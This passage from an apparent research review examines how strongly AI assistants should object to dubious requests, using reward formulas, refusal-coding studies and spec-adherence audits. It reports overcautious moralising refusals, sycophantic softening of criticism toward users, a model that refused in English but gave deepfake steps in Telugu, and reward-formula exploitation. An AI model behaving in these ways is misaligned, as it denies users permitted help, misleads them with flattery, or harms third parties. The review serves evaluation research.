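For most risky requests, OpenAI wants a "safe completion", in which the assistant briefly explains why it can't do everything the user asked, then helps as far as it safely can. In one sample, a user asks how to build a remotely detonated bomb. The assistant declines to give instructions for weapons but offers to explain how engineers approach remote activation in safe products. This offer is slightly alarming, since a bomb-maker might also want that explanation, and it shows that the policy depends heavily on who decides what counts as safe.

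OpenAI has trained its models to prefer safe completions since GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) describe the method in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. Earlier training taught models to judge the user's intent and then either comply fully or refuse outright. The newer method judges the reply. One score, $s$, measures how well the reply keeps to the safety rules, and another, $h$, measures how helpful it is, including help through a safe alternative. The model's reward is the product of the two:

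$$r = h \times s$$

A reply that badly breaks the rules scores almost nothing, however helpful it is. Among safe replies, the more helpful ones score higher. The table applies this to the false reference, with invented scores.

| Reply | Helpfulness | Safety | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| The finished forgery | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| "I can't help with that." | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.1 |
| A blank layout and an offer to write an honest letter | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.6 |

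If training rewarded only the decision to refuse, the last two replies would score the same, and training wouldn't favor the better one. Scoring the better reply higher corrects the bias against partial compliance that Zheng and colleagues found in most reward models. Requiring the reply to explain what is missing discourages the vague partial compliance they tested.

However, the reward has no term for how strongly the assistant objects. An assistant could offer the blank layout, tell the applicant he should be ashamed of himself, and still earn 0.6 unless the graders marked the insult as unhelpful. Safe completion is a graded policy for how much to help, so a developer who also wants a graded policy for moral comments has to score them separately.

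OpenAI also makes an exception when users state a criminal purpose, and says the assistant should then simply refuse. A strict reading would deny the blank layout to an applicant who admits that his old landlord won't vouch for him. He is also the person who most needs to hear that he could write an honest letter instead. The same document allows the assistant to suggest alternatives gently in such cases, so a sensible reading would let it suggest the honest letter.

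### A formula for choosing the force

The model that Wen and Williams published in 2022 is an attempt to score the objection itself. They call it simple and naive, and they offer it mainly to bring out what a better model would need. For a single listener, the value of a reply is

$$U = |S_a - S_i| - |S_a - S_c| - \beta\,|S_a - S_c| - I \times F$$

$S_a$ is the actual severity of the act, $S_i$ is how severe the listener thinks it is, and $S_c$ is how severe the reply makes it seem. $F$ is the face threat of the reply, and $I$ is how much the listener cares about his image in front of those present. $\beta$ weights an extra penalty for misstating the severity.

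The difference between the first two terms is the moral benefit. If the listener badly underestimates how wrong the request is and the reply conveys this accurately, it corrects a large error. The third term penalises dishonesty in either direction, and the last term is the social cost. With several listeners, one adds up the values for all of them.

Suppose severity and face threat both run from 0 to 1, and $\beta$ and $I$ are both 0.5. If the landlord has not agreed to the reference, its severity is 0.7, but the applicant thinks it is 0.3. If the landlord has agreed, the severity is only 0.1, and the applicant knows that. These numbers and the values for the replies are invented.

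| Reply | Severity conveyed | Face threat | Total if the reference is false | Total if the landlord agreed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | 0 | 0 | −0.65 | −0.15 |
| Hedged question | 0.3 | 0.1 | −0.25 | −0.35 |
| Stated concern | 0.5 | 0.3 | −0.05 | −0.75 |
| Refusal with a reason | 0.7 | 0.45 | 0.175 | −1.125 |
| Blame | 0.95 | 0.9 | −0.425 | −1.725 |

When the reference is false, a refusal conveys the severity exactly, so the two terms for misstatement are zero. The applicant's error was 0.4, and the penalty for face threat is half of 0.45, or 0.225. Subtracting the penalty from the error gives the refusal a score of 0.175. Blame scores lower because it exaggerates the severity by 0.25 and has twice the face threat. If the landlord has agreed, silence scores highest, and each step up the ladder lowers the score.

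An assistant often doesn't know which case it is in. Wen and Williams assume that the robot already knows how severe the act is, but one can extend the model by averaging the two totals according to the chance, $p$, that the reference is false. For the three replies that matter most, this gives

$$\text{silence: } -0.15 - 0.5p$$

$$\text{hedged question: } -0.35 + 0.1p$$

$$\text{refusal: } -1.125 + 1.3p$$

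Silence and the hedged question score the same when $p$ is one third, and the question and the refusal score the same when $p$ is about 0.65. So the assistant should write the letter without comment if the chance of forgery is below a third, ask a hedged question if it is between a third and about 0.65, and refuse with a reason if it is higher. For example, when $p$ is 0.5, the question scores −0.3, silence −0.4 and the refusal −0.475.

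Blame scores 0.6 less than the refusal in both cases, so it is never the best option, however certain the assistant is about the forgery.

The stated concern is also never the best reply, but only by a small margin. If its face threat were 0.25 instead of 0.3, it would be the best reply for values of $p$ between about 0.63 and 0.67. The shape of the formula matters even more than the numbers. Wen and Williams count errors in proportion to their size, which gives little credit to a compromise between two possible severities. Squaring the errors instead would make large ones count disproportionately. The concern would then be the best reply when $p$ is above about 0.78, and the refusal would never be best, even if the forgery were certain. The experiments with people don't favour either version. A company that published thresholds from such a formula would be claiming far more precision than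 it had.

### What the formula leaves out

The model has no term for the harm that a reply prevents. An assistant that called the forgery a serious wrong and then wrote it anyway would score the same as one that conveyed the same severity and refused. This is a large omission for a policy about requests, because whether the act happens may depend on the assistant's help.

A rough correction is to subtract a further 0.5 whenever the assistant silently writes a letter that turns out to be false. This assumes that a question at least delays the letter until the applicant answers. Asking then becomes better than silence when the chance that the letter is false is about 18%, rather than a third. If the harm counts for 5, as it might in a case closer to the aunt's savings, the threshold falls below 4%. So an assistant should ask a question even when the chance of grave harm is small, though it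 should not accuse anyone on such weak evidence. A full version would also subtract something when an innocent user doesn't get the help he needs.

The formula also scores a question as a weak statement and leaves out the answer. If every applicant answers truthfully, the assistant can refuse the forgers and write the letter for everyone else. If the question's only drawback is its face threat of 0.05, asking is then better than silence when the chance of forgery is above about 6%, and better than an immediate refusal when it is below about 95%. If every forger lies, asking achieves nothing and is always slightly worse than silence. OpenAI's ban on testing questions makes sense if most people with bad intentions lie when asked. In experiments by Köbis and colleagues, people cheated less when they had to spell out the cheating, which suggests that at least some would not lie.

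The applicant's own view of the forgery, $S_i$, has no effect on the choice because it adds the same amount to every reply's total. The ranking is the same for a man who thinks references are a formality and one who knows he is committing fraud. The penalty for dishonesty is a multiple of the error that the formula has already subtracted, so raising $\beta$ only increases the weight of accuracy relative to face. A better model would give some credit for leaving out what the user already knows.

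The term $I$, the importance of the listener's image, is more worrying. If it rises from 0.5 to 1, the assistant should stay silent until the chance of forgery reaches about 0.42 and should not refuse until about 0.79. If $I$ is above about 1.7, a hedged question scores higher than a refusal even when the assistant is certain that the letter is a forgery. The formula can therefore soften the verdict because it is likely to hurt the user, which is sycophancy. A designer can prevent this by first fixing the severity that the reply must convey, then choosing the wording with the least face threat.

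The formula counts every face threat as a harm, but Wen and Williams acknowledge that some may do good, for example when a harsh reply makes a stronger impression on someone who is learning. They also warn that a robot given too much credit for this might look for chances to shame people in public. In the landlord example, blame would score higher than the refusal only if each unit of face threat did about 1.33 units of good, against 0.5 units of harm. The confrontation experiment by Czopp and colleagues gives no reason to expect such a benefit, since hostility added resentment but no improvement.

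Ten identical listeners multiply every term by ten, so the best reply doesn't change. But if each extra listener adds less face threat than the last, as Wen and Williams suggest, while the moral terms still grow in proportion to the audience, a bigger audience favours a stronger objection. That may be right when the listeners share a mistaken idea about what is acceptable, but it seems wrong for one employee's doubtful expense claim in a group chat, where his colleagues may need no correcting.

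Finally, the moral benefit is calculated as if the listener believes the reply. The formula has no term for reactance, which could lead a user to dismiss the reply.

### Rules, scores and judgement

A developer could write the policy as fixed rules for categories of request, as a scoring formula, or as principles that the model applies using its own judgement. For the false reference, a rule might read, "If a user wants a document in the name of someone who hasn't agreed to it, refuse and mention the missing consent." A principle might read, "Make clear how serious the act is, and leave out judgements of character that the facts can't support."

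Rules are more predictable than a formula or judgement. A user can look them up, and an outsider can check whether a reply broke one. In 2025 OpenAI explained the many defaults in its document by saying that a model could in theory work out the right behaviour from higher principles, but that doing so each time would be impractical and would make its behaviour harder to predict. A formula is predictable only to someone who knows the numbers the model assigned to a request, and these would usually be hidden. Judgement is the least predictable, since two users with the same problem may describe it differently and get different replies.

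The three forms also go wrong in different ways. A rule fails in cases its writers didn't foresee, but it fails the same way for everyone, which at least makes the mistake easy to find. A rule against helping people evade their landlord's conditions would wrongly apply to the pregnant tenant, the kind of error that Pattison and colleagues documented. A formula fails when its inputs are wrong. For example, if developers estimate face threat from people's ratings, the formula will reproduce the raters' gender stereotypes. An assistant that uses judgement can handle an unforeseen case, but a persistent user can also argue with it, and its errors may be too scattered for the company to notice.

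Rules are probably the easiest to train, because a human or automated grader can check whether the reply mentioned the missing consent. A formula could supply the scores that training already uses, but the model would also learn to exploit the formula's errors. If the estimate of face threat depended heavily on the word "wrong", for instance, the model would learn to avoid that word and might not become any kinder. Principles need many worked examples, including hard ones, and graders who agree on what good judgement looks like.

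Anthropic sees a further risk in training narrow rules. Its constitution gives the example of a model that learns always to recommend professional help when a user raises an emotional topic, even when this doesn't serve the person. The model might conclude that it cares more about protecting itself than about the user. By the same reasoning, a model trained to attach a moral remark to every doubtful request might start moralising in other conversations too. The worry is reasonable, but a vague principle could also generalise badly, and in ways that are harder to trace.

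In practice, Anthropic and OpenAI both combine rules and judgement. Anthropic has a short list of absolute prohibitions and relies on judgement for nearly everything else. Mowshowitz thinks that OpenAI's document still consists of principles and rules of action, and that its contrast with Anthropic's emphasis on character has, if anything, widened. OpenAI, however, describes the update to its Model Spec as a move towards judgement. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need to understand human intentions and values to act well in situations their instructions don't cover.

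A graded policy could use the same combination. For each kind of case, it would set the weakest and strongest acceptable objections and let the model choose within that range. The table shows how this might look.

| Request | Help | Weakest objection | Strongest objection |
|---|---|---|---|
| A flattering job title on a CV | Make the change | Hedged question | Stated concern |
| A reference, when the landlord's consent is unknown | Draft it for him to approve | Hedged question, or a stated assumption that he will sign | Stated concern |
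| A reference, when the landlord has refused | Blank layout or an honest letter | Refusal with a reason | Statement that the act is wrong |
| Secretly moving an aunt's savings | None with the transfer | Statement that the act is wrong | The same, with the likely harm to her |

The weakest objection guards against sycophancy and the strongest against moralising. Current documents mostly deal with moralising. OpenAI's 2025 text, for example, allows but does not require an assistant that refuses to help with a crime to mention that the act is illegal and what could follow. The table's entries are judgement calls, and someone could reasonably let the flattering job title pass without comment. The table is useful because reviewers could disagree about an entry and change it, which is difficult with a general instruction to be honest but not preachy.

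A formula could still be useful without choosing any replies. Developers could run it on thousands of requests and look at the cases where its results differ from those of the bands.

### Ending the conversation

An assistant can also respond by closing the chat. In August 2025 Anthropic gave Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 this ability in its consumer apps. The company meant it as a last resort for extreme cases of persistent abuse or harmful requests, after repeated attempts to redirect the user had failed. Claude was not to use it when someone might be at risk of harming themselves or others. The user could start a new chat immediately or edit an earlier message and continue from there. Anthropic introduced the feature mainly because it is unsure whether its models have welfare that abuse could damage, not to punish users.

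Ending a conversation doesn't fit neatly on the ladder, which ranks what an assistant says. An assistant that closes the chat without a word states no moral judgement, which would put it on the first step. But the user may well take this as worse than blame, much as a caller does when the other person hangs up. Ending the chat also withholds far more than a refusal does, because the applicant who asked for a forged letter also loses any help with an honest one.

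Ending the conversation therefore belongs with the decision about whether to help, as a step beyond refusing a single request, and it needs its own conditions. Severity is a poor guide to when an assistant should do it. The nephew's plan is the worst of the three running examples, but while the conversation is open, the assistant can tell him that the bank may still be able to recover money he has already moved. The assistant can't stop him from leaving, but if it ends the conversation itself, it gives up that chance, and he can take the same plan to a new chat that may know nothing about the first.

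Repeated abuse is a better reason to leave, because it concerns how the user is behaving in the conversation rather than how wrong his plan is. If someone politely asks for the forged reference five times, the assistant can give the same short refusal each time. Before leaving, an assistant should warn the user and explain why in plain words. It should stay when a user is in distress. OpenAI wrote in its 2025 text that the assistant should never quit a conversation about mental health.

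## How can calibration be measured, and how do today's models do?

A company with a graded policy needs to check whether its models follow it. A model is well calibrated if the force of its objections matches what the requests warrant. The studies that come closest to measuring this examine either how models word their refusals or whether models follow their developers' published rules. Neither kind gives a calibration score, but both are useful for designing a test that would.

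### Coding a refusal in three layers

Li and colleagues labeled each of their 3,200 replies in up to three layers. The first, the action layer, records whether the model did all, part or none of what the user asked. The other two apply only to refusals. The second records whether the main reason given is the wrongness or harm of the act, the company's rules or a claimed inability, or whether no reason is given. The third records whether the refusal is explicit and which of eleven further features it contains, such as an apology, a hedge, sympathy, condemnation of the request or an offer of other help.

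The 200 requests came partly from a standard safety test and partly from real conversations with chatbots. They covered 14 categories of harm, including violent crime, hate, defamation, self-harm and specialised advice. The 16 models came from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, xAI, Meta and Alibaba. Four of them were repeats of others on the list with step-by-step reasoning switched on. This made little consistent difference, so the study effectively compared 12 models.

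Two of the researchers independently coded 100 replies. They measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which corrects for agreement by luck:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is how often two coders agree and $p_e$ is how often they would agree by chance. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance. The researchers' kappa was 1 for actions and reasons and averaged 0.95 for wording. They had developed the coding rules themselves over three rounds of practice, so outsiders would probably agree less.

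GPT-5.5 then coded the full set. On the 100 replies, it matched the researchers' final labels for 95 of the actions and 72 of the 77 reasons. It was fairly good at recognising open condemnation (a kappa of 0.79) and worse at recognising implied criticism, where a model recommends something else as the better thing to do (0.59). Claude Opus 4.8, the second judge, found only 6 of the 20 implied criticisms that people had marked. A test of moralising that relies on AI judges may therefore miss implied criticism.

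### What the refusals contained

The models refused 77% of the time and complied at least partly 21% of the time. In most of the remaining cases, a provider's safety filter blocked the reply. Of the 2,461 refusals, 70% gave an ethical reason, 6% cited rules, 1% claimed inability, and the rest gave no reason. Nine in ten refusals were explicit. More than half offered help with something else, and 39% provided some.

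The published rates for each model imply that about 62% of all refusals condemned the request. The models differed enormously, as this selection shows.

| Model | Ethical reason | Condemned the request | Apologised | Gave alternative help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 8% | 4% | 94% | 7% |
| GPT-5.3 | 87% | 61% | 4% | 39% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 89% | 88% | 40% | 42% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 92% | 82% | 1% | 44% |
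| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75% | 91% | 4% | 67% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 18% | 10% | 0% | 5% |
| Qwen3-32B | 75% | 72% | 61% | 45% |

GPT-4o nearly always used a stock phrase, apologising and saying that it couldn't assist. GPT-5.3 usually explains what is wrong with the request. That gives users more information, but it is somewhat at odds with OpenAI's rule against preachy refusals. Companies have since released newer models, which may behave differently.

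OpenAI and Anthropic models from early 2024 apologised in more than 90% of their refusals, while those from early 2026 did so in 0% to 4%. Li and colleagues ask whether the companies intended this. The change may matter to users, because people in the experiments by Mott and colleagues found the robot's formal reply the most appropriate, and that reply included an apology. But an apology seems out of place in a reply to someone who plans to rob his aunt.

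None of the refusals contained a hedge that softened the refusal itself, such as "I don't think I can do this." The study coded only the wording of refusals, so it can't show whether models object mildly in other replies. A hedged question like "Has your old landlord agreed to this?" usually comes in a reply that hasn't yet refused anything.

About 40% of the refusals in the self-harm category condemned the request. That was the lowest rate of any group of categories, and these replies also contained the most sympathy and apologies. Li and colleagues still find it worrying, partly because British clinical guidance recommends a non-judgemental attitude. But the figure probably includes some fairly harmless remarks. One sample reply that they coded as condemning says it isn't "safe or ethical" to encourage or assist someone in self-harm. This criticises what the assistant would be doing if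 it helped, which is much milder than telling the reader that they are doing wrong, though a reader in distress might not notice the difference.

### Why the gravest requests didn't draw the most condemnation

A proportionate model would condemn requests for help with violent and sexual crimes most often. Models refused these requests most explicitly, but they used their strongest moral language in response to other requests. They also expressed sympathy surprisingly often, in 23% of refusals about sex-related crimes compared with 8% of those about hate.

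The mix of models that refused in each category has too small an effect to explain this result. GPT-4o, which hardly ever condemns anything, refused every request about violent crime but only 42% of those about defamation, so it made up a larger share of the violent crime refusals. But if each model condemned at its own average rate in every category, about 64% of the refusals about violent crime would condemn the request, compared with 65% of those about defamation.

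More likely, the models replaced condemnation with other responses. They offered alternative help least often in this group, which suggests many flat refusals. Some replies expressed concern for the user instead of criticism. When asked for chat rooms that distribute child sexual abuse material, Claude Opus 4.6 declined and gave the number of the Stop It Now helpline. When asked how to injure a person with a knife, Claude Sonnet 3.7 suggested talking to a mental health professional if the user was having thoughts of harming others.

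Li and colleagues argue that this kind of concern can be a disguised judgement, since it implies that the user is mentally ill. The objection is reasonable for the reply about the knife, which assumes a lot from one request. It is weaker for the helpline, because warnings that pointed people to anonymous help in the Australian field trials deterred them nearly as well as legal threats did.

Training may also produce this pattern. OpenAI's sample replies included a reason for declining to write racist jokes but none for declining to help grow a pathogen. A model trained on such samples would give the least explanation when refusing the worst requests. The study covered only finished replies, so it can't test this possibility.

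The coding also records only whether a refusal condemns the request, not how strongly. "This is inappropriate" counts the same as "This would be a terrible crime." So the models might condemn the most serious requests less often but more severely. A person who asks how to maim somebody also presumably knows it's wrong, so a short refusal may work nearly as well as one that says so. The results are therefore stronger evidence that models moralise about less serious requests than that they are too soft on the worst ones.

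The study did not test how users react to any of this. It calls for research on whether different refusals affect users' shame, trust and attempts to argue with the model.

### Do models follow their developers' rules?

In *SpecEval*, Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues (2025) tested the more basic question of whether models do what their developers have publicly promised. They split three companies' published rules into 118 statements and had GPT-4.1 write test prompts for each. The final set had 20 prompts per statement. They then collected replies from 16 models and asked AI judges whether each reply obeyed the statement it was testing.

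The study's main measure, three-way consistency, has each company's model judge whether its own answers follow the company's rules. If GPT-4.1 judges that it broke OpenAI's rules, OpenAI can hardly blame an outsider's interpretation. Anthropic's model obeyed its company's rules about 82% of the time, OpenAI's 76% and Google's 64%. Google's score means little, because its rules came from a 2022 paper about a research chatbot called Sparrow. The prompts also came from a search for difficult cases, so the scores don't show how often models break the rules in ordinary use.

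When a company uses its model to judge that model's own responses, the judge may also miss the model's faults. For example, a model that lectures people may rate those lectures as appropriate.

OpenAI's rules at the time limited most refusals to a sentence and banned preachiness. One prompt was a request for a fake recruiter's message to trick a named marketing manager into entering his details in a bogus job application. GPT-4.1 apologised and said it couldn't assist. Claude 3.7 Sonnet listed what was wrong with the plan and mentioned ethical ways to do such research. Gemini 2.0 Flash called the request "dangerous and unethical" and added that building genuine relationships is far more valuable than deceiving people. All three judges passed GPT-4.1's refusal and failed the others.

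The judges applied the rule correctly, but the rule is a poor measure of calibration. The request involves fraud against a real person, so saying it's wrong isn't obviously excessive. Gemini's advice about relationships is a better example of moralising, because it doesn't address the fraud. The test counts both remarks as the same violation. Anthropic and Google had also never promised to keep refusals to one sentence.

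A judge can also follow the wording of a rule too closely. In another example, a user says that a friend is unconscious beside a pool, an ambulance is on its way, and nobody else knows how to resuscitate him. All the models shown gave instructions. The judges failed the replies because OpenAI's rule called for a disclaimer and only generic advice. Ahmed and colleagues blame the rule's wording, since the replies did what its title, preventing imminent harm, suggests.

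They also asked three people to judge 60 replies, and the people barely agreed with one another (kappas of 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02). The researchers point out that kappa can be misleadingly low when most replies get the same label. Suppose two people each pass 90% of the replies. They would agree 82% of the time by chance, so if they actually agree 84% of the time, kappa is only 0.11. The AI judges agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but agreement this low doesn't show that the judges were right.

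Li and her co-author agreed almost perfectly when they recorded what a reply contained, such as an apology. The raters in *SpecEval* agreed less, but they had to decide whether a reply was good enough under a rule, which is much harder. A test of calibration should therefore separate the two steps. Coders can first record how forceful each objection is, and someone else can decide how forceful it should have been.

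Newer audits cover more ground. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* breaks Anthropic's document into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's into 197, and tests models under pressure over several turns. In March 2026, OpenAI released its own tests to measure how well its models follow the Model Spec (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). In *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence*, Chan argues that developers should report how closely their models follow such documents. These reports would be useful, but current documents don't set out degrees of objection, so a model could follow them perfectly and still be badly calibrated.

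### A simple calibration score

Suppose a panel uses the first five steps of the ladder to rate how strong an objection each of five increasingly serious requests deserves. The panel might want no comment on a thank-you letter (1) and a hedged question about the flattering job title (2). For a landlord's reference, it might want a stated concern if nobody knows whether he has agreed (3) and a refusal with a reason if he has said no (4). For the request involving the aunt's savings, it might want a statement that the act is wrong (5). Three invented models then answer the same requests.

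| | Objections to the five requests | Average bias | Mean error | Slope |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel's choice | 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 | | | |
| Model A | 3, 3, 3, 3, 3 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 |
| Model B | 1, 2, 3, 4, 4 | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| Model C | 2, 3, 4, 5, 5 | +0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 |

If the panel wants force $w_i$ for request $i$ and the model gives $f_i$, the three scores are

$$\text{bias} = \frac{1}{n}\sum (f_i - w_i)$$

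$$\text{mean error} = \frac{1}{n}\sum |f_i - w_i|$$

$$\text{slope} = \frac{\sum (w_i - \bar{w})(f_i - \bar{f})}{\sum (w_i - \bar{w})^2}$$

Bias shows whether a model is too harsh or too soft overall. Mean error shows how far it typically is from the panel's choice in either direction. The slope shows how much the model's objections strengthen when the panel wants them one step stronger, so the ideal slope is 1.

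Ranking models by average bias alone would put model A first, even though it treats a thank-you letter and a theft the same way, because its excessive concern about the letter cancels out its weak response to the theft. Model A is also perfectly consistent, which some tests would reward. *Consistency Is Not Validity* (2026) avoids this mistake by separately measuring whether a model's moral verdict stays the same when the options are reordered and whether the model resists being swayed by the user's own framing of the story.

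Model C's objections are each one step stronger than model B's. Model C can tell which requests are worse but is too severe, so its developer might only need to soften its wording. Model A still needs to learn which requests are worse.

Even these three scores can miss a model that puts requests in the wrong order. A fourth model that gave 2, 1, 3, 5, 4 would have no bias, a mean error of 0.8 and a slope of 0.8, at least as good as model C on every measure. Yet it would object more strongly to the thank-you letter than to the inflated job title, and more strongly to the forgery than to the theft, which users would find confusing. A tester can catch this by counting how many pairs of requests a model puts in the wrong order. The fourth model gets two of the ten pairs wrong, while model C gets none wrong and has one tie.

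The arithmetic also treats all the steps as equally large, which they surely aren't. Going from saying an act is wrong to blaming the user may do more damage than going from silence to a hedged question. Reasonable panel members will also disagree. One way to allow for this is to count a reply as an error only when it falls outside the range of objections that most of the panel would accept.

### Requests that differ in one fact

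A model's score may depend on how someone happened to phrase five requests. A better test uses requests that are identical except for one fact. For example, a user could ask for the same reference each time, adding that his old landlord has read the draft and will sign it, that he hasn't asked the landlord yet, or that the landlord has refused. The objection should get stronger across the three versions. The test can also include changes that should make no difference, such as more formal wording or a mention of the user's star sign.

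Small changes in how a moral conflict is described affect models' verdicts. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026) altered such descriptions and recorded how often four models' verdicts changed. Shifting the narrator's perspective reversed the verdict 21% to 27% of the time. Edits designed to push the verdict towards one side did so only about 9% to 12% of the time. A tester therefore needs several wordings for each level of severity, since the result from a single pair could easily reflect a quirk of phrasing.

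*Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* is a good model for this kind of test. The experiment used 200 posts from the Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly in a quarrel. Seven models first judged the narrator's actions as those of a third person, then received the same post as a message from the user. When the narrator was the user, the models dropped between 28% (Claude Sonnet 4.5) and 46% (Llama 3.3) of their critical verdicts. Changes in the other direction were rare, and Claude made none.

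The coding counted any reply that implied the person had acted wrongly as criticism, however kindly it was worded. This makes the result fairly strong evidence of sycophancy and not just tact. Part of the gap may still come from the instructions, since only the third-person version explicitly asked the models to comment. The gap also doesn't show which verdict was right. In the third-person version, Claude criticised 94% of the narrators and Qwen 2.5 criticised 58%, so some models may have been too harsh there.

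The researchers then told the models how the user had been feeling. This widened the gap for most models, especially when the user was lonely or distressed. Gemini 2.5 Flash withheld criticism 17 to 25 percentage points more often. Models often avoided taking a position instead of openly approving, so a test that looks only for approval would miss much of the problem. A calibration test could vary the user's mood in the same way.

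### Harmless and harmful requests in one score

A safety classifier had marked all 200 requests in the study by Li and colleagues as unsafe. A model that also lectured users over harmless requests would score no worse on such a test. A test with only harmless requests has the opposite fault, since a model that never objects to anything would get full marks.

A tester could include both kinds and combine the results so that success on one can't make up for failure on the other. If $m$ is the share of harmless requests on which the model moralises and $a$ is the share of harmful ones that it approves, one such score is

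$$(1 - m)(1 - a)$$

When the two success rates are multiplied, a model that never objects and one that always objects both score 0, whereas averaging the rates would give each model 50%. A model that makes each mistake 10% of the time scores 0.81. Testers should report the two rates alongside the combined score, because a company would need to fix the two kinds of mistake in different ways. For example, the supportive instructions that Barmina and colleagues tested made a model refuse more requests of both kinds.

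Evaluations also need to score help and objection separately. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026) describes a request for ways to run a deepfake advertisement featuring a brand's spokesperson without permission. Two models refused in English but answered in Telugu, and one of them gave a step-by-step procedure with a short section on ethics at the end. The AI judge accepted that answer because it discussed ethics. An assistant that forged the reference and then added a paragraph about honesty might pass for the same reason.

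Tone labels can hide similar mistakes. In *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026), an AI judge must choose one main tone for each answer from a list that includes supportive, neutral and patronising. But a reply can both sympathise with the applicant's search for a flat and tell him that the letter would be dishonest. Li and colleagues coded each feature separately, which records both.

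### Who should grade the replies?

Users' approval is the easiest source of grades to collect, since millions of people already click on a thumb or vote for one of two answers. But grading by approval rewards sycophancy. A man who wants a forged reference can see at once whether he got it, but the landlord it would deceive doesn't get to rate the answer. The *Science* study by Cheng and colleagues found that even users who want honest advice may not recognise flattery.

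AI judges don't have this interest in the outcome, but they may lean the other way. In *AI vs. Human Judgment of Content Moderation*, Pasch (2025) had GPT-4o and Llama 3 70B judge the Chatbot Arena contests from his earlier study of users' votes. The table shows the percentage of contests that each kind of reply won, lost and tied.

| Reply | Users | GPT-4o | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary answer | 36 / 33 / 31 | 46 / 44 / 9 | 50 / 47 / 3 |
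| Help with an ethical concern | 38 / 34 / 28 | 46 / 46 / 8 | 49 / 49 / 2 |
| Ethical refusal | 8 / 51 / 41 | 31 / 50 / 19 | 27 / 58 / 15 |
| Technical refusal | 16 / 46 / 39 | 27 / 59 / 14 | 24 / 66 / 9 |

Ethical refusals won nearly four times as often when GPT-4o was the judge as when users were. This somewhat overstates the difference, because the AI judges seldom declared a tie, and fewer ties mean more wins for all types of response. But ethical refusals lost about half their comparisons with either judge, so the drop in ties was almost entirely matched by more wins. For technical refusals, the drop in ties was split about evenly between wins and losses. GPT-4o therefore seems to favour ethical refusals in particular, and Llama does too, though less strongly.

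Pasch also adjusted for the reply's length, its similarity to the prompt and the rival model's behaviour. With these adjustments, an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 32 percentage points when users judged, 12 when GPT-4o did and 23 when Llama did. Unlike users, both AI judges penalised technical refusals more than ethical ones.

His explanation is that developers train models to refuse harmful requests, so the models treat refusals as good behaviour when they act as judges. This is plausible, but the study didn't examine how the judges' training affected them. A simpler explanation may be that the AI judges had no stake in the requests, whereas the human voters had written them and wanted answers. People with no stake might also be kinder to ethical refusals, just as onlookers in the robot experiments approved of objections they might have resented if the robot had objected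 to them. A researcher could separate the two explanations by showing the same contests to people who didn't write the prompts.

Whatever the cause, the difference matters for training. If a developer uses AI judges to score replies, the model may learn to refuse more than users want, and then help to judge the next model. An older paper, *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (2023), gives further reasons for caution. It found that AI judges could favour an answer because of its position or length, and might prefer their own answers.

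Users' votes and AI judgements are both biased, and there is no reason to think the right answer lies halfway between them, so it would be better to use them for separate tasks than to average them. An AI judge can record whether a reply refuses, gives a reason or condemns the act, while people check a sample and code the implied criticisms themselves. A panel that includes people in the new landlord's position and people who have struggled to find a flat can decide beforehand, without seeing any replies, how strong the objections should be. Users' approval is still a useful measure of how annoying the assistant is, but it shouldn't decide whether the objection was deserved.

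### What happens after the first reply

Li and colleagues tested one request at a time, and Pasch left out longer conversations, but users will argue with many objections. A test could have the applicant ask for the reference, receive an objection, and then reply in one of several ways. The assistant should change its verdict if he reports that his old landlord has now agreed to sign, but not if he repeats the request, gets angry, or insists that everyone does it.

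The panel can judge whether an objection was proportionate, but not whether it did any good. To find out, researchers would have to vary the strength of the objection and count how many people go ahead anyway, as in the adapted die-roll task. They should also include people with an innocent reason for the same request, to see how many give up on something they were entitled to do.

Such an experiment needs to be fairly large. Suppose 40% of people go ahead with a dishonest claim after a mild objection, and a firmer one reduces this to 30%. A study would need about 350 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Comparing all five steps would take about 1,750 people, and more if the true differences were smaller. A company with millions of users could easily run a study of this size, but it would have to find a dishonest act that is real enough to tempt people and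 harmless enough to permit.
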